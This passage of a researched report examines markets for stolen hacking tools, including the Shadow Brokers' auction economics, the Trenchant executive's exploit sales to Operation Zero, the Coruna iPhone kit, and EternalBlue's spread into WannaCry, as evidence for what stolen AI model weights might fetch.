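Buying stolen state secrets is a crime in many countries, and a buyer of these tools also had to worry about the NSA. According to Motherboard, the publicity around the leak made a purchase extremely risky. The Shadow Brokers evidently knew of these fears, because in their October post, as Goddijn records, they asked whether buyers would be receiving stolen goods and whether the Equation Group would come after them.

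Paying in bitcoin added to the risk that a buyer would be identified. The ledger doesn't name anyone, but investigators can often identify people whose coins pass through an exchange that checks its customers' identities. IBTimes UK reported that researchers considered the auction a joke, partly because bitcoin transfers are so easy to trace. A large bid would have immediately attracted investigators and journalists. The Shadow Brokers faced the same risk when they tried to spend the money. Gigamon (2017), a network security company, suggested that this may be why the group switched to Zcash for its subscription.

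Governments had less to fear from the courts, and eWeek doubted that anyone else would need the files at a price near the one the group named. But a government that bid openly would have revealed its interest to the NSA, which could then have watched for the stolen tools in that government's attacks.

### How much a bid was worth

A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of how these doubts combine. Suppose that the tools would be worth $1 million to a particular bidder. The bidder thinks there is a 50% chance that they are genuine and still work, a 30% chance that the group would deliver them to the winner, and a one-in-five chance of winning. All three have to go right, so the average value of the bid is:

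$1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = $30,000

Because the auction is all-pay, anyone who bids more than $30,000 on these assumptions will lose money on average.

In an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays, the same bidder could offer up to $150,000, because losing would cost nothing. But the all-pay rule wouldn't necessarily have reduced the group's income, since five such bidders paying $30,000 each would also have brought it $150,000. The rule hurts the seller most when bidders expect a much richer rival. A small company that expected to bid against a government would put its chances far below one in five, and would probably not bid.

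The missing closing date reduces the figure further. If rivals have unlimited time to outbid the bidder, the chance of winning might fall to one in ten, and the bid would be worth $15,000. The tools also lose value while the bidder waits. If they lose 10% of their value each month and the auction lasts six months, they will keep about 53% of it (0.9 to the 6th power), and the bid would be worth roughly $8,000. Even this is probably too high, because the seller can avoid delivering the tools by never closing the auction. On 28 August the group promised to give the auction one more week, but it was still open in October.

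Without a closing date, bidders could also end up paying more than they had planned. Someone who has sent $30,000 and then falls $5,000 behind can retake the lead for a little over $5,000. The $30,000 is gone either way, so the extra payment may seem worthwhile. But the rival can reason the same way, and both may spend more than the tools are worth. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. A bidder who expects this has good reason not to send the first payment.

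The $8,000 bid in this example is still more than nine times the highest bid that Sophos saw. The risk of exposure could explain the gap. Doubts about quality and delivery reduce the value of a bid, but never to zero, whereas the expected cost of exposure is subtracted from what remains. If bidding carried a 1% chance of legal trouble that would cost the bidder $1 million, the expected cost would be $10,000. That is more than the $8,000 the bid is worth, so the bidder would do best not to bid.

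The 2017 subscription is a rough test of this explanation. It removed some of the obstacles by setting a fixed price and a payment deadline and by using currencies that were harder to trace. It seems to have attracted a few customers who each paid far more than anyone bid in the auction. But WannaCry had also just drawn attention to the group's tools, so it's hard to say which change mattered most.

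### The CD Projekt Red auction

In February 2021, hackers claimed to have found a buyer for source code (the human-readable text of a program) they had stolen from the Polish video game developer CD Projekt Red. The company had refused to pay them a ransom. If the sale was real, someone paid for a stolen file despite most of the obstacles above.

The hackers who stole the Cyberpunk and Witcher source code auctioned it on a criminal forum called Exploit, and had thought about the terms more carefully than the Shadow Brokers. Statt's *Cyberpunk and Witcher hackers auction off stolen source code* reported an opening price of $1 million, bid increments of $500,000 and a price of $7 million to buy everything outright. Bidders had to deposit 0.1 bitcoin, which kept out people who weren't serious. The auction would close 48 hours after the last bid. The sellers also offered to use a guarantor, a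 third party who would make sure neither side cheated. An analyst from the security company KELA downloaded some of the material and thought it was genuine. Buyers also had less reason to worry about delay, because source code doesn't stop working when someone issues a patch.

On 11 February, two days after the company disclosed the break-in, the sellers closed the auction. MCV's *CD Projekt Red’s stolen data has reportedly been sold* quotes their announcement, which said they had accepted a satisfactory offer from outside the forum, on condition that they didn't distribute the data further. Tom's Hardware's *Hacked Witcher 3, Cyberpunk 2077 Source Code Allegedly Sold* (2021) reports that the security account vx-underground also said someone had bought the material, but didn't know the price. Engadget (2021) couldn't identify the buyer. Because the deal supposedly took place outside the forum,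 it isn't clear whether the guarantor was involved.

About a month later the data was for sale again. IT Pro's *Hackers auction stolen CD Projekt data with ‘charity fundraiser'* described a website, probably run by the same hackers, that offered the passwords to the encrypted files for $10,000 each. The files dated from 13 March. Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft had predicted in February that the data would probably leak.

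If there was a buyer, the sellers appear to have broken their promise of exclusivity within weeks, and the buyer could do nothing about it. The sellers may instead have invented the buyer to end a failed auction without embarrassment. The second offer fits either explanation, so the case is at best weak evidence that a stolen secret can fetch millions, and no evidence that a buyer can get reliable exclusivity.

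By June the files were circulating more widely. Video Games Chronicle's *Stolen CD Projekt data including Cyberpunk’s source code has reportedly leaked* reported that the hackers had left development kits for several games consoles unencrypted to prove that the rest was real. It gave the price of a password as $10, possibly a misreading of the "10k$" in the hackers' note. CD Projekt's *Security breach update* said the company believed the stolen data was circulating online. It warned that the company couldn't confirm the contents or rule out that someone had altered them, a possibility that anyone who downloaded the files also had to consider.

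A few years later the hackers returned under a new name and published a 750-gigabyte archive. heise's *Ransomware* reported that the code for The Witcher 3 and two other games was already open to everyone, and fans had built working versions from it. The code for Cyberpunk 2077, the most valuable part, was still encrypted. The hackers were asking the public for $40,000 to release the password and hadn't yet raised the money.

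## Stolen exploits that did sell: the Trenchant case and the Coruna kit

In April 2022 Peter Williams, using the name John Taylor, offered an exploit to Operation Zero, a company in St Petersburg that buys hacking tools. They agreed on a price of about $240,000. Williams was an Australian executive at Trenchant, the unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and a few allies. By the summer of 2025 he had sold Operation Zero eight tools stolen from his employer and received about $1.3 million, some 130 times what the payments to the Shadow Brokers' public bitcoin address had been worth when they arrived.

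### The contracts with Operation Zero

Operation Zero is an exploit broker, a business that buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. The Record reports that Operation Zero marketed exploits to foreign intelligence agencies and customers from non-NATO countries. In September 2023 it publicly offered between $200,000 and $20 million for certain mobile phone exploits.

Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, and in 2016 he joined one of the firms that later became Trenchant. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams had full access to that network. He copied the tools onto a portable hard drive in Washington and Sydney, moved them to his own computer and removed details that pointed to him or the company. Then he sent them to the broker in encrypted form.

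Williams signed a separate written contract for each tool, always under the name John Taylor. The journalist Kim Zetter describes the terms, drawn from a court filing, in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zero Day, 2025). Operation Zero generally made its first payment after checking that the code worked, and promised more if it kept working. Williams could also earn money by repairing an exploit that a change to the target software had disabled. In one case he agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month.

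Prices are public for three of the eight tools. Williams sold the first for $240,000. In December 2023 he agreed to sell a second for $2 million, in line with the prices Operation Zero had advertised that September. In June 2025 he sold the eighth for $500,000, with $300,000 due that month and the rest in two instalments. These three contracts total $2.74 million. He was promised a little over $4 million for all eight, so the other five must have averaged roughly $250,000 each.

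Some reports say that Williams made $1.3 million and others say up to $4 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* states that his contracts were worth up to $4 million and that he received $1.3 million. The earlier court filing had mentioned upfront payments of more than $1.3 million, and Zetter wondered whether he had collected further instalments. But at sentencing, prosecutors put his total receipts at about $1.3 million, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. That is about a third of the contracts' maximum value. At least some of the rest wasn't due yet, since the last instalment for the eighth tool was scheduled for September 2025 and he confessed in August.

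The usual figure for his employer's loss, $35 million, is less certain. The U.S. Department of Justice says Williams admitted to a loss of that size. Zetter traces the number to an interview in which Williams told the FBI what he thought just two of the tools were worth. Prosecutors asked the court to order repayment of the full $35 million, but in May 2026 it ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of an earlier $1.3 million, Zero Day reported. Even $10 million is nearly eight times what Williams earned from the thefts. One likely reason for the gap is that Trenchant could sell the same tool to agencies in several countries, while Williams sold each tool once.

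### Discovery, sentence and sanctions

The FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools*, reports that L3Harris recognised a stolen component on sale because it still contained company-specific data, which Williams had evidently missed when he cleaned the files.

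Trenchant had just promoted Williams to general manager, so he oversaw the internal inquiry into his own thefts. The company fired another employee, whom Williams had accused of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. Meanwhile, Williams signed the $500,000 contract and delivered the eighth tool days before he met FBI agents on 2 July 2025. At a second meeting on 6 August, the agents showed him copies of his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

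On 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house in Washington and a large collection of watches. The same day, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, this was the government's first use of a law that allows sanctions for serious thefts of American trade secrets.

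### How the private sale avoided the auction's problems

Williams didn't have to advertise because his buyer, Operation Zero, had already done so. Prosecutors said he picked the broker because it paid the highest rates on the open market. Its published prices also gave him a starting point for negotiations, which Charlie Miller had lacked when he tried to sell exploits in 2007. The broker would look for the final users, so Williams never had to approach a government himself.

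Such brokers can exist because many agencies want exploits but lack the size or skills to develop them. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, points out that this is true even within the United States, where many agencies have a legitimate use for hacking tools. The NSA is reluctant to share its own with agencies that might use them carelessly. Private firms like Trenchant supply the US and its allies, and Operation Zero offers a similar service to countries outside NATO. Someone with stolen model weights would have to find a buyer with a similar need.

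Operation Zero may never have known who John Taylor was. If so, his credibility came from the tools. He let the broker test them before it paid, whereas the Shadow Brokers wanted the money first. Williams therefore risked handing over an exploit and getting nothing, which had also worried Miller. But Operation Zero depended on outside suppliers, and it would have had trouble finding them if it had become known for cheating them.

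The instalments also protected the broker against patches. If Apple or Google fixed a vulnerability a month after the sale, the broker could stop paying unless Williams supplied a working update. A buyer who paid the Shadow Brokers in full would have borne that loss alone.

Having eight sales instead of one also helped. The first price was about an eighth of the second, so each side could see whether the other kept its word before $2 million was at stake. After that, either side would have lost the next deal by cheating. The Shadow Brokers' subscription also offered the prospect of repeat business, but it had no cheap first deal to build trust.

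Selling the tools secretly kept them valuable for longer. Trenchant learned of the leak two and a half years after the first sale, while the NSA could start warning manufacturers as soon as the Shadow Brokers posted their files. Operation Zero also had little to fear from American courts, and the sanctions came only after it had bought the tools and resold some of them. Williams was more exposed to prosecution, and the contracts that protected him against a dishonest buyer became evidence against him.

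The arrangement did not solve the problem of exclusivity. Trenchant still had the originals, and Williams couldn't control what the broker did with its copies. He sold at least one more tool even after he recognised code he had written and sold to Operation Zero being used by a broker in South Korea. His lawyer told the court that he had chosen the tools he thought least likely to cause harm, but he had no say over who would use them. The Treasury, in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, said that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", which it did not name. One of the people the Treasury sanctioned for helping Zelenyuk is an alleged member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked American hospitals with ransomware, but there is no public evidence that the gang received the tools.

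Williams also had better tools to sell than the Shadow Brokers. He could take current ones from a company that was still developing them, and he knew some of the code well enough to maintain it. The Shadow Brokers' tools were older, so the group might not have earned much by quietly approaching a broker either. It is also hard to know how typical Williams was. The public knows about him because the FBI caught him, and thieves who fail to sell to a broker have no reason to tell anyone.

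### Coruna's three users

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a set of iPhone exploits that had passed between several parties without any public sale. The kit, which its developers apparently named Coruna, contained 23 exploits and worked on iPhones running versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023.

An iPhone has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits, each getting past one layer. Coruna had five complete chains. An attack began when someone opened a web page containing the kit's code, which checked the visitor's iPhone model and iOS version and chose exploits to match. The first exploit gave the attacker a foothold in the browser. Others got around a processor check that makes such bugs harder to use, then broke out of the sandbox, the restricted area in which the browser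 runs web pages. The last ones took control of the operating system's core.

Google first captured part of an exploit chain in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against carefully selected targets. Google named neither the customer nor the company. The chain relied on a browser vulnerability that Apple had patched in January 2024, so the vulnerability was no longer a zero-day, although someone may have exploited it before the patch.

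That summer Google found the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and industrial suppliers. The code attacked only selected iPhone users in a particular area. Google attributed this campaign to a group it suspects of spying for Russia.

By the end of the year, Coruna was on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, most of them about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The sites attacked vulnerable iPhones anywhere in the world. Google attributed them to a financially motivated group operating from China. The exploits installed a program that searched the phone's notes for terms such as "backup phrase", which might lead to the words that unlock a cryptocurrency wallet. The program also had modules for 18 wallet and finance apps.

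This final program and the exploits appear to have different authors. The exploits came with extensive notes in native English, while the program's log messages were in Chinese, and Google thought a language model might have written some of its comments. So the thieves could take expensive exploits made for spying and attach their own, simpler software for stealing money.

The security company iVerify had found the kit independently, as SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* reports. iVerify called the campaign the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones and iPads, according to The Hacker News (2026).

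### How the kit may have changed hands

Google says it is unclear how Coruna spread from one user to the next, but says the pattern suggests an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. The evidence is indirect, because Google saw three groups use the same kit but saw no payment or contract between them. Attackers can also copy exploits without buying them, by recording an attack as Google did. However, the criminals mistakenly put a debug version of the kit online, with the developers' internal code names still readable. A victim's phone would not normally receive that version, so someone probably gave or sold the criminals more than a recording.

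A second-hand market would make economic sense, because criminals can still use exploits that are no longer worth much to spies. Apple had patched the newest of Coruna's browser vulnerabilities almost two years before the fake financial sites appeared.

Press reports have connected Coruna to Trenchant, though Google's report does not mention Trenchant. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes iVerify telling WIRED that the kit had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled other tools publicly attributed to the US government. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. They spoke anonymously, but both knew about the company's iPhone tools.

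If they are right, Williams's sales would be an obvious way for the kit to have reached Russia. But the public court documents identify the stolen tools only as Items 1 to 8 and don't name the products they attacked. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* notes that TechCrunch's report mentions the Williams case but leaves it unclear how Coruna leaked. Even if Trenchant wrote the exploits, someone other than Williams could have passed them on, perhaps a customer who had bought them legally. Two of Coruna's exploits also use vulnerabilities that were used in Operation Triangulation, an earlier spying campaign that Kaspersky uncovered in 2023. The same people weren't necessarily responsible, since separate teams can use the same flaw.

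Neither case documents the whole route from theft to mass use. Investigators know that Williams stole his tools and that Operation Zero resold some of them, but the targets of any attacks with them aren't public. The Coruna attacks are well documented, but how the kit changed hands is not. Still, a thief who sells quietly to one careful customer can't count on the tool staying with that customer. The Williams case shows that a private buyer may resell a stolen tool, and Coruna shows that an exploit kit can reach ordinary thieves without anyone publishing it.

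Quiet sales also give defenders less warning. After a public dump, software makers can download the files and see which vulnerabilities to patch. When tools are sold in secret, software makers depend on the owner or the authorities to warn them. Franceschi-Bicchierai asked Apple and Google about the vulnerabilities behind the tools that Williams sold, because it wasn't clear whether the US government or L3Harris had alerted the companies affected. Neither company replied, nor did L3Harris.

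## Who was behind the auction and whether it was meant to sell

The Shadow Brokers may not have cared whether anyone bought the tools. If they held the auction only to attract attention, they had no reason to offer terms a buyer could accept, and the little money they made is poor evidence of what the tools were worth. If they badly wanted money, the amount is more informative, because even a determined seller with genuine goods earned very little. Anyone who uses the auction to predict what a thief could get for stolen model weights therefore has to consider who the sellers were and what they wanted.

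The thief and the seller may also have been different people. Schneier thought the files almost certainly came from several sources at the NSA. The firewall tools seemed to come from a staging server, a machine outside the agency's network where its hackers keep tools for operations. But the group also published an analyst's working files, apparently from an internal NSA computer, on an operation against SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for payments.

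Fifteen months after the first post, the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* reported that the leak included three complete tool kits, which suggested that someone might have carried them out on a thumb drive. The leak also included PowerPoint presentations and other files that hackers don't use in operations, so a hacker carelessly leaving tools on a server probably doesn't explain the whole collection. Officials still didn't know whether an outsider had hacked the agency, an insider had leaked the files, or both.

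### A warning from Russia

When the group appeared, the US government was considering how to retaliate for the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, which it blamed on Russia. Edward Snowden guessed that Russia was behind the leak too. He took the leak as a warning that someone could prove that the US was responsible for any attacks launched from the server that had held the tools.

Schneier (2017), in *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, recalled making a similar guess in August 2016. He reasoned that whoever took the files had kept quiet for three years and now wanted the world to know about the theft. He could think of only two governments that might behave this way, Russia and China, and he bet on Russia. He thought Russia was revealing where its hackers had been and what they could do to the United States in order to warn President Obama against imposing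 sanctions over the DNC hack. He dismissed the auction as "PR nonsense" and expected the encrypted file to contain random data.

Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, took the encrypted file more seriously. According to Roberts (2016), in *A Second Snowden at the NSA?*, Weaver called it a "blackmail file" because the group could publish the password if the NSA displeased it. He suspected that the file described how the NSA gets into networks, which would help its targets detect the agency. An auction would have been good cover for blackmail, since it gave the group a reason to publish an encrypted file without making an open threat.

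The file turned out to be genuine. When the group gave away the password in April 2017, Schneier admitted he had been wrong about the file, though he still thought Russia was a more likely culprit than China. Weaver's theory held up better because it depended on the file being real, but the contents seem to have been of little use as a threat. A day after his post, Schneier added that there didn't appear to be much in the file.

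American officials also strongly suspected Russia. They told reporters that the group's gradual releases resembled the slow publication of the Democratic emails, according to the Star-Advertiser. Russia also had a grievance, because American security companies had been publishing reports on Russian government hackers since 2014. Officials believed that Russian intelligence was retaliating by using Kaspersky's research on the Equation Group to hunt for the NSA's secrets. Russian hackers obtained NSA tools at least once, by copying them from the computer of an employee of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit, who had taken them home. It isn't publicly known whether the Shadow Brokers' files came from that computer.

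The weak point of the Russian theory is that Russia would have been giving up tools that, as Schneier himself argued, were worth much more to a government if kept secret. He allowed that secrecy would have mattered less if Russia knew the NSA had already discovered the theft, which he thought possible. But he thought the group's apparent indifference to the consequences pointed to someone who wasn't thinking strategically, such as a lone hacker.

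The timing is also a problem for the theory that the leaks were a warning to Obama. A warning made sense in August 2016, but the group published its most powerful tools three months after he left office. It said it had released the password partly because President Trump had attacked a Syrian airfield, which Russian forces also used. Russia had reason to object to that attack, but the group wrote as a disappointed Trump supporter in a post titled "Don't Forget Your Base". The writer was either an American voter or the Russian government posing as one.

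### An NSA insider

James Bamford, a journalist who has written extensively about American intelligence agencies, argued that an NSA employee had probably stolen the tools. According to Roberts, Bamford reasoned that someone other than Snowden must have taken the files, because they seemed to date from October 2013, five months after Snowden fled, and weren't in his archive. Bamford also doubted that Russia would publish the tools or try to sell them, because manufacturers would then patch the vulnerabilities and make the tools worthless. Matt Suiche, who had analysed the free sample, also suspected an insider.

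Bamford's argument about worthless tools is stronger evidence against Russia than for an insider, because an insider who wanted to sell them would also have lost their value by advertising. Better evidence for an insider came in April 2017, when the group attacked Jake Williams on Twitter after he had written about it on his company's blog. The group correctly identified him as a former TAO hacker, which he had never disclosed, and mentioned technical details of classified operations he had carried out. Williams told reporters that the group knew things most of his TAO colleagues hadn't known. He concluded that whoever wrote the post was either a well-placed insider or someone who had stolen a lot of operational data. A foreign agency with the right files could have made the same post, so it doesn't prove that an insider was involved.

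The group's writing also seemed American. Its broken English looked fake to many readers, and its posts referred easily to the Freedom Caucus in Congress, the Alien and Sedition Acts and the end of the federal fiscal year. A Russian agency trying to look American could have produced these posts, but it would have needed a writer who knew the United States well.

Weaver objected that the group didn't behave like Snowden, who had released selected information to draw attention to the surveillance of ordinary citizens. The Shadow Brokers released tools for use against foreign governments, which most people would consider a normal part of the NSA's work. Schneier added that a whistleblower wouldn't have waited three years. These are good arguments against an insider with a political cause, but an employee who was resentful or wanted money would have had no reason to imitate Snowden.

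In its search for a possible insider, the NSA gave employees polygraph tests, suspended some of them and asked some TAO staff to hand over their passports, according to the Star-Advertiser. It paid particular attention to people who had also worked at the CIA, because WikiLeaks was publishing the CIA's hacking tools in 2017 and one person might have leaked both collections. The search led to no public charges over the Shadow Brokers.

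### Harold Martin

The best-known suspect was Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked with TAO in a support role from 2012 to 2015. FBI agents raided his house in Maryland two weeks after the auction began. They found about 50 terabytes of government information, including much of what the Shadow Brokers had, in the house, his car and an unlocked shed.

Two Kaspersky researchers alerted the NSA to Martin. Axios' *Kaspersky Lab helped nab alleged classified data thief* (2019) reports that a Twitter account tied to him sent them cryptic messages half an hour before the group announced the auction. One message was a request to speak to "Yevgeny", apparently the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, and another read "shelf life, three weeks". An investigator could easily have taken the messages for an offer to sell the tools before they became public.

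But the Shadow Brokers kept posting while Martin was in custody. They signed their messages with a private cryptographic key, so anyone could use the matching public key to check that the later posts came from someone who held the same private key. Martin could not have written those posts from jail. He could have had a partner with the key, or someone could have stolen the files from him. Officials said they didn't believe he had deliberately supplied the material, but they examined whether thieves or hackers had targeted him. If they had, the timing of his Twitter messages would be a striking coincidence.

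The court case didn't explain the messages. emptywheel's *Hal Martin Sentencing Leaves All Questions Unanswered* (2019) points out that Martin's Twitter account would have been easy to hack, so someone else might have sent them. At his sentencing, however, his lawyer seemed to accept that Martin had sent them, but denied that he had intended any transaction. When the judge raised the timing, the prosecutor would confirm only that it was among the facts of the case.

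On 19 July 2019 the judge sentenced Martin to nine years in prison for keeping national defence information. DW's *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data* (2019) reports that the judge acknowledged there was no evidence Martin had meant to pass it on. His lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder, while prosecutors said the material was too well organised for a hoarder. In *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland did not mention the Shadow Brokers. It complained that Martin's crimes had diverted substantial investigative resources, which emptywheel took as a sign that prosecutors didn't think he was behind the leak.

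### A genuine attempt to make money

The group may simply have been bad at selling. It made one offer after another for fourteen months and complained when nobody paid. It also lowered some of its demands sharply, and by December 2016 it was offering a whole collection of tools for a thousandth of the sum it had asked for in August.

The initial figure of about $500 million is weaker evidence of a hoax than it seems. Roberts described it as the group's price for the file, but it was the total that would have triggered a further public release, and a bidder could have won the password for much less. The group's later prices were high but not ridiculous for working exploits, and a seller who knew little about the market could have chosen them in good faith.

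Schneier doubted that ordinary criminals were responsible. He thought criminals would have profited directly by putting the exploits into worms and viruses, and he couldn't see why they would wait three years while half the world's intelligence agencies had reason to pursue them. But the group may have obtained the files from another thief in 2016, which would explain the delay. A group without the skill or nerve to attack anyone might also have thought selling was safer.

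Other behaviour is harder to explain if the group was running a business. It insulted security experts, who were among its most likely customers, and wrote long political messages. It never closed its auction properly. Most importantly, it gave away the Windows tools in April 2017, three months after offering them for about $680,000. The group started a subscription a month later, so it may have released the tools to prove that its other goods were real, though that would have meant giving away what were probably the best tools it had.

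Repeated offers don't show that the group meant to sell, because each one brought more news coverage, and someone who only wanted publicity would also have made them. Actions that gained the group no publicity are more useful evidence. For the subscription, it switched to currencies that hide payments, and it sent at least one apparent customer a file, though a disappointing one. Whoever controlled the bitcoin address also moved $24,000 out of it despite the risk of being traced. These actions suggest that someone in the group wanted the money by 2017, even if money wasn't the original purpose.

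The motives could have been mixed or could have changed over time. A state could have started the affair as a warning and let the people who ran it keep the proceeds, or a thief could have turned to politics when the sales failed. The terms of the August 2016 auction suit publicity better than profit, while the subscription looks more like a real attempt to sell. Whatever the motive, the auction's receipts are a poor measure of demand. Peter Williams's contracts with Operation Zero are better evidence, because both sides were clearly trying to make a deal.

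The group's identity is still unknown in late 2026, and no one has been publicly charged with publishing the tools. SecurityWeek's *Mystery of NSA Leak Lingers as Stolen Document Case Winds Up* noted in 2019 that the US government had never announced whether it suspected insiders, Russian intelligence or someone else. Dave Aitel, a former NSA employee who founded Immunity, said then that "anything could be true". The NSA may know more than it has disclosed. The published files contained operational notes and identifying information, so its investigators could probably work out which computers the files came from, but they might still not know who took the files or wrote the posts.

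### Chinese groups that already had some of the tools

At least one outside group besides the Shadow Brokers had NSA tools. Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in 2019, describes a spying group of the same name, also known as APT3, that used some of them more than four months before the auction. Symantec doesn't name countries in such reports, but CBS News described the group as linked to China.

On 31 March 2016 Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a tool called Bemstour, and an hour later used it against an educational institution in Belgium. Bemstour installed a version of DoublePulsar, the NSA backdoor that the Shadow Brokers published a year later. To do so, Bemstour combined two Windows vulnerabilities, both zero-days at the time. One let the attackers corrupt the computer's memory, and the other revealed how that memory was arranged, which they needed to know to run their own code.

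The memory-corruption vulnerability was the one behind EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, two other NSA exploits in the April 2017 release. *Software is infrastructure* gives a slightly different account, in which Chinese groups had EternalBlue's vulnerability by February 2016. Symantec's own report supports neither the link to EternalBlue nor the date. Buckeye seems to have found the second vulnerability itself, and Microsoft didn't patch it until March 2019, after Symantec had reported it.

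Buckeye's tools probably didn't come from the Shadow Brokers' collection. Its version of DoublePulsar contained code for newer versions of Windows and an extra layer of disguise that Symantec thought the original developers might have written. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, the NSA program for managing these exploits, so it had probably obtained only a few of the tools.

Symantec favors the explanation that Buckeye recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tools from the recording. Charlie Miller faced the same risk when he considered demonstrating an exploit on a buyer's computer. Symantec also considered a poorly secured NSA server and a leak by an insider, but found less technical support for either.

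A second Chinese group had actual NSA files, not just a recording. In *The Story of Jian*, a study for the security company Check Point, Itkin and Cohen (2021) examined an exploit they call Jian, which Microsoft had attributed to APT31, also known as Zirconium. Jian gives an attacker with limited access to a Windows computer full control of it. Itkin and Cohen searched for other programs containing the same unusual table of settings and found NSA files from the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release. One of these, EpMe, exploits the same vulnerability and dates from 2013 at the latest.

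Jian and EpMe were too similar for it to be a coincidence. They arranged data in memory in the same way and shared arbitrary values that had nothing to do with the vulnerability, including a pair of characters that made no sense together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Itkin and Cohen thought it very unlikely that both had borrowed these from an unknown third party, so one developer had almost certainly copied the other.

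Several details indicate that APT31 copied the NSA's exploit rather than the reverse. Both exploits named a window "h", the name that the NSA exploits Itkin and Cohen examined had used since 2008 whenever they needed a window. Jian also contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the vulnerability. The code had a purpose in the NSA's version, EpMe, which shared a component with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 had apparently kept the code without understanding why it was there. Its developers had also added a note that wrongly called the flaw an "overflow".

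The core of Jian is dated 27 October 2014, almost two years before the auction, and APT31 seems to have finished the whole tool in May 2015. Because Jian reproduced features of both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of EpMe, Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had the NSA's files themselves. They suggest three ways APT31 could have got them: from a Chinese computer that the NSA had attacked, from someone else's network that both were watching, or by breaking into the NSA's infrastructure. In the first two cases, APT31 would not have had to steal anything from the agency, because the NSA would have sent the files there itself.

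Neither discovery shows who the Shadow Brokers were. If APT31 broke into NSA infrastructure, it could have taken much more than EpMe, but nobody has published evidence that it did. In *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, Schneier (2021) still described the later leak as probably the work of hackers affiliated with the Russian government.

The discoveries confirm that a buyer in 2016 couldn't have obtained exclusive use of the whole collection. They also show that keeping an exploit secret from the software's maker can leave the exploit owner's country exposed. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the vulnerability in March 2017. Itkin and Cohen think the target was probably American. If so, Chinese hackers attacked an American organisation with a copy of an American exploit, through a vulnerability the NSA had known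 about for at least three years.

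## From free release to WannaCry and NotPetya

Within eleven weeks of the Shadow Brokers' release of EternalBlue, the NSA's exploit for Windows file sharing, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya had used it to disrupt hospitals, ports and factories. The way each worm spread suggests that the leak accounts for a large share of WannaCry's damage and that its share of NotPetya's is much harder to measure, though people often blame the leak for all of it.

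### The NSA's warning and the March patch

The NSA knew that EternalBlue was dangerous. Early versions crashed so many target computers that staff called it EternalBlueScreen, after the blue Windows error screen. NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Goodin reports these details in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*, citing former employees who spoke to The Washington Post. One of them feared that a target might capture the exploit and use it against the US Department of Defense. Officials discussed telling Microsoft, but the agency kept using the exploit.

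A former official told the Post that the first Shadow Brokers release, in August 2016, led to a debate within the Obama administration. The stolen exploits had already lost some of their intelligence value, so the administration decided that the NSA would alert the affected companies. It isn't clear why Windows users then had to wait until March 2017 for a patch. The NSA may not have known that EternalBlue was among the stolen files until January 2017, when the group advertised a set of Windows tools that included DoublePulsar.

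The Post's sources were anonymous, but there is circumstantial evidence that the NSA warned Microsoft. Five weeks after the January advertisement, Microsoft cancelled its monthly release of patches for the first time, citing a last-minute problem. When it released the patch for EternalBlue's vulnerability on 14 March, it didn't credit anyone with finding the flaw, although it usually does. The company would neither confirm nor deny that the NSA was its source. Nobody has published the exact date of the warning, but the cancelled release suggests that Microsoft knew by mid-February.

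The public heard much less. Two days after the patch, the US government's computer emergency team posted a short notice, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), encouraging users to install the update because an attacker could take control of their computers. The notice didn't mention that thieves already had a working exploit. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, complained to the Post that no senior official had told the world how serious the vulnerability was.

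The quiet approach probably helped attackers more than defenders. A louder warning would have drawn attackers' attention to the vulnerability as well, but skilled attackers could already work out where to look by comparing the program before and after the patch.

### The April releases

On 8 April the Shadow Brokers gave away the password to the file they had tried to auction. The file contained mostly older tools for systems such as Solaris and attracted much less attention than the next release.

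The group published the Windows tools on Good Friday, 14 April. Paganini (2017), in *Microsoft says it has fixed exploits leaked by Shadow Brokers in March*, gives the size of the download as only 117.9 megabytes. Matthew Hickey, who soon tried to crowdfund a subscription to the group's files, called the release a "Microsoft Apocalypse", according to Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017). At first, several researchers thought that many of the exploits were zero-days.

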